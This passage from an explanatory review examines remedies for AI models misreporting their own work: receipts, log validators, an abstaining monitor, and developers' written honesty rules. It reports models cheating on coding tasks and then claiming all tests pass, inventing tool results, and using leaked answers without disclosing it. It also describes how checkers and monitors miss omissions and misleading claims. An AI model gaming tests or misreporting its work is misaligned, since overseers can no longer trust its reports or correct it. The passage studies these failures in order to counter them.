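Even at the lower figure, receipts would make process claims much more useful. In the theory section, a real pass on a thorough test suite justified 99% confidence in a program, but a reported pass justified only 95% if a tenth of the reports were invented. Receipts that removed 94% of the invented reports would raise that 95% to 98.8%.

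These errors were easier to catch than many real ones. Basu simulated an invented call by inserting a reference to a receipt number that didn't exist, but a model that just writes "I tested this thoroughly" gives the program no number to look up. The model also has to supply the labels, and open-weight models did so in only about 85% of responses.

Developers could also use receipts in training. In the previous section's example, falsely reporting that the tests passed earned 1 point if the grader missed it, and an honest "I couldn't run the tests" earned 0.4. If the grader compared reports with receipts and caught 94% of the false reports, a false report would earn an average of only 0.06.

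### What a receipt can't show

A record that links a claim to a source can be genuine even when the source doesn't support the claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such records, called receipts, which tie a sentence in an answer to an exact passage in a source and to the steps the agent had taken by then. Their system caught all 144 attempts to tamper with the records. But it also accepted all 16 misleading claims in a separate test, because its simplest check of meaning tested only whether at least half the words in a claim appeared in the source. By that rule, a page that says "NATO has 32 members" supports the claim "NATO has 31 members". A stricter check that looked for conflicts wrongly accepted 7% of unsupported claims, and 9% when the errors were of a new kind.

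*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes using programs for whatever they can check mechanically and a separate faithfulness checker for claims that need interpretation.

Omissions are harder to catch. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models attempted coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. Three of the models cheated in 264 sessions in all and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72. As the paper points out, a model that writes "all tests pass" after cheating is telling the literal truth. A program that checks the log for a passing run will find one and miss the omission.

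A checker can expose such omissions only if it has a list of everything the model should have reported. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore requires a list of expected records, fixed in advance, as well as enough evidence for each claim. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the harness similarly lets an agent stop only when every required claim has a valid receipt and repeating the calculation gives the same value. A coding harness could require the results of all forty tests, so that the agent couldn't mention only the three that passed.

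### Validators and a monitor that abstains

Gurram's validator uses the log of a finished session to check whether the agent called the right tools with the right inputs, whether any bookings or orders went through, and whether the tool results support the values in the answer. Because the tools were simulated, the validator could repeat their calls, and it reproduced all 10,396 logged results it tried. Its verdict differed from that of most of the human annotators in 18 cases. The tool results supported the validator in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and were unclear in the other two.

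The validator works only if the right calls are known. The benchmark's answer files contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so Gurram had to derive the right calls from the requests. Repeating a call is also harder with live web search, because the same query may return different pages an hour later.

Gurram also built a simple monitor that runs alongside the agent and withholds its answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contains a number that doesn't appear in any tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

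Withholding a third of the answers at random would have lowered that share to 37.1%. Only about 4 of the 23 points therefore came from choosing which answers to withhold, and even that advantage disappeared when Gurram scored the runs with the validator. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 100 of those wrong, whereas a random selection would have included about 130 wrong ones. Differences between the two runs may account for some of this shortfall, but the result gives no reason to use the monitor.

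The rule about numbers did particularly badly, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The rule about tool errors caught real problems, but many of them came from a harness that didn't tell the model what inputs each tool expected. Adding that information helped more than watching for the errors. When Gurram did so, most of the errors vanished and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28% to 55%.

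### What the developers' written rules ask

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when that would, or should, change what the user does. By that test, a model could leave out a slight doubt about a film's release date but not about a drug dose.

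The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The reward used by Damani and colleagues puts them in the same order. If a hedge means 50% confidence and no answer scores 0, the five outcomes receive rewards of 1, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −1.

The constitution asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, including honesty about what it did, what it didn't do, and any mistakes it made. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The Model Spec forbids misleading users through false statements or omissions, and asks models to be open about their actions. Under either document, it would therefore be dishonest for a model to report "all tests pass" if it had cheated to pass them.

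A written rule affects behaviour only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI says it taught GPT-6 Astra the Model Spec by having it work through many varied examples of its principles being applied. Anthropic also trains Claude on its constitution, yet in the test described earlier, Mythos 5.1 at least 70% of the time used leaked answers without saying so.

### Which remedies reach frontier models

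| Remedy | What it addresses | What it misses | Where developers or researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration rewards | Stated confidence | False process claims | Models with up to 7 billion parameters |
| Confessions | Broken instructions and false process claims | Failures the model hasn't noticed | GPT-5 Thinking, in a small training run |
| Receipts and log validators | Invented or misreported tool results | Wrong source data, and omissions unless the harness requires a full list | Mostly simulated tools and inserted errors |
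| Gurram's monitor | Repeated tool errors | Invented results when no tool ran | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small open-weight models |
| Written rules | Confidence and process claims | Whatever training fails to instil | Current Claude and GPT models |

DeepSeek's proof-writing model is much larger than the models in the calibration studies, and its training rewarded honest self-assessment. But as the section on self-verification showed, a model that is 70% confident scores better under that reward if it claims certainty. Large models could train with a Brier penalty as small ones do, provided they start with enough accuracy or a low enough λ that giving up doesn't earn more reward than trying.

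GPT-6 Astra made false process claims a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding test, which is the best evidence that such claims can fall in a frontier model. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating when it arises. But it changed many things between the two models, from the data in early training to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which change made the reports more honest. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions of the same model that each leave out one of the changes.
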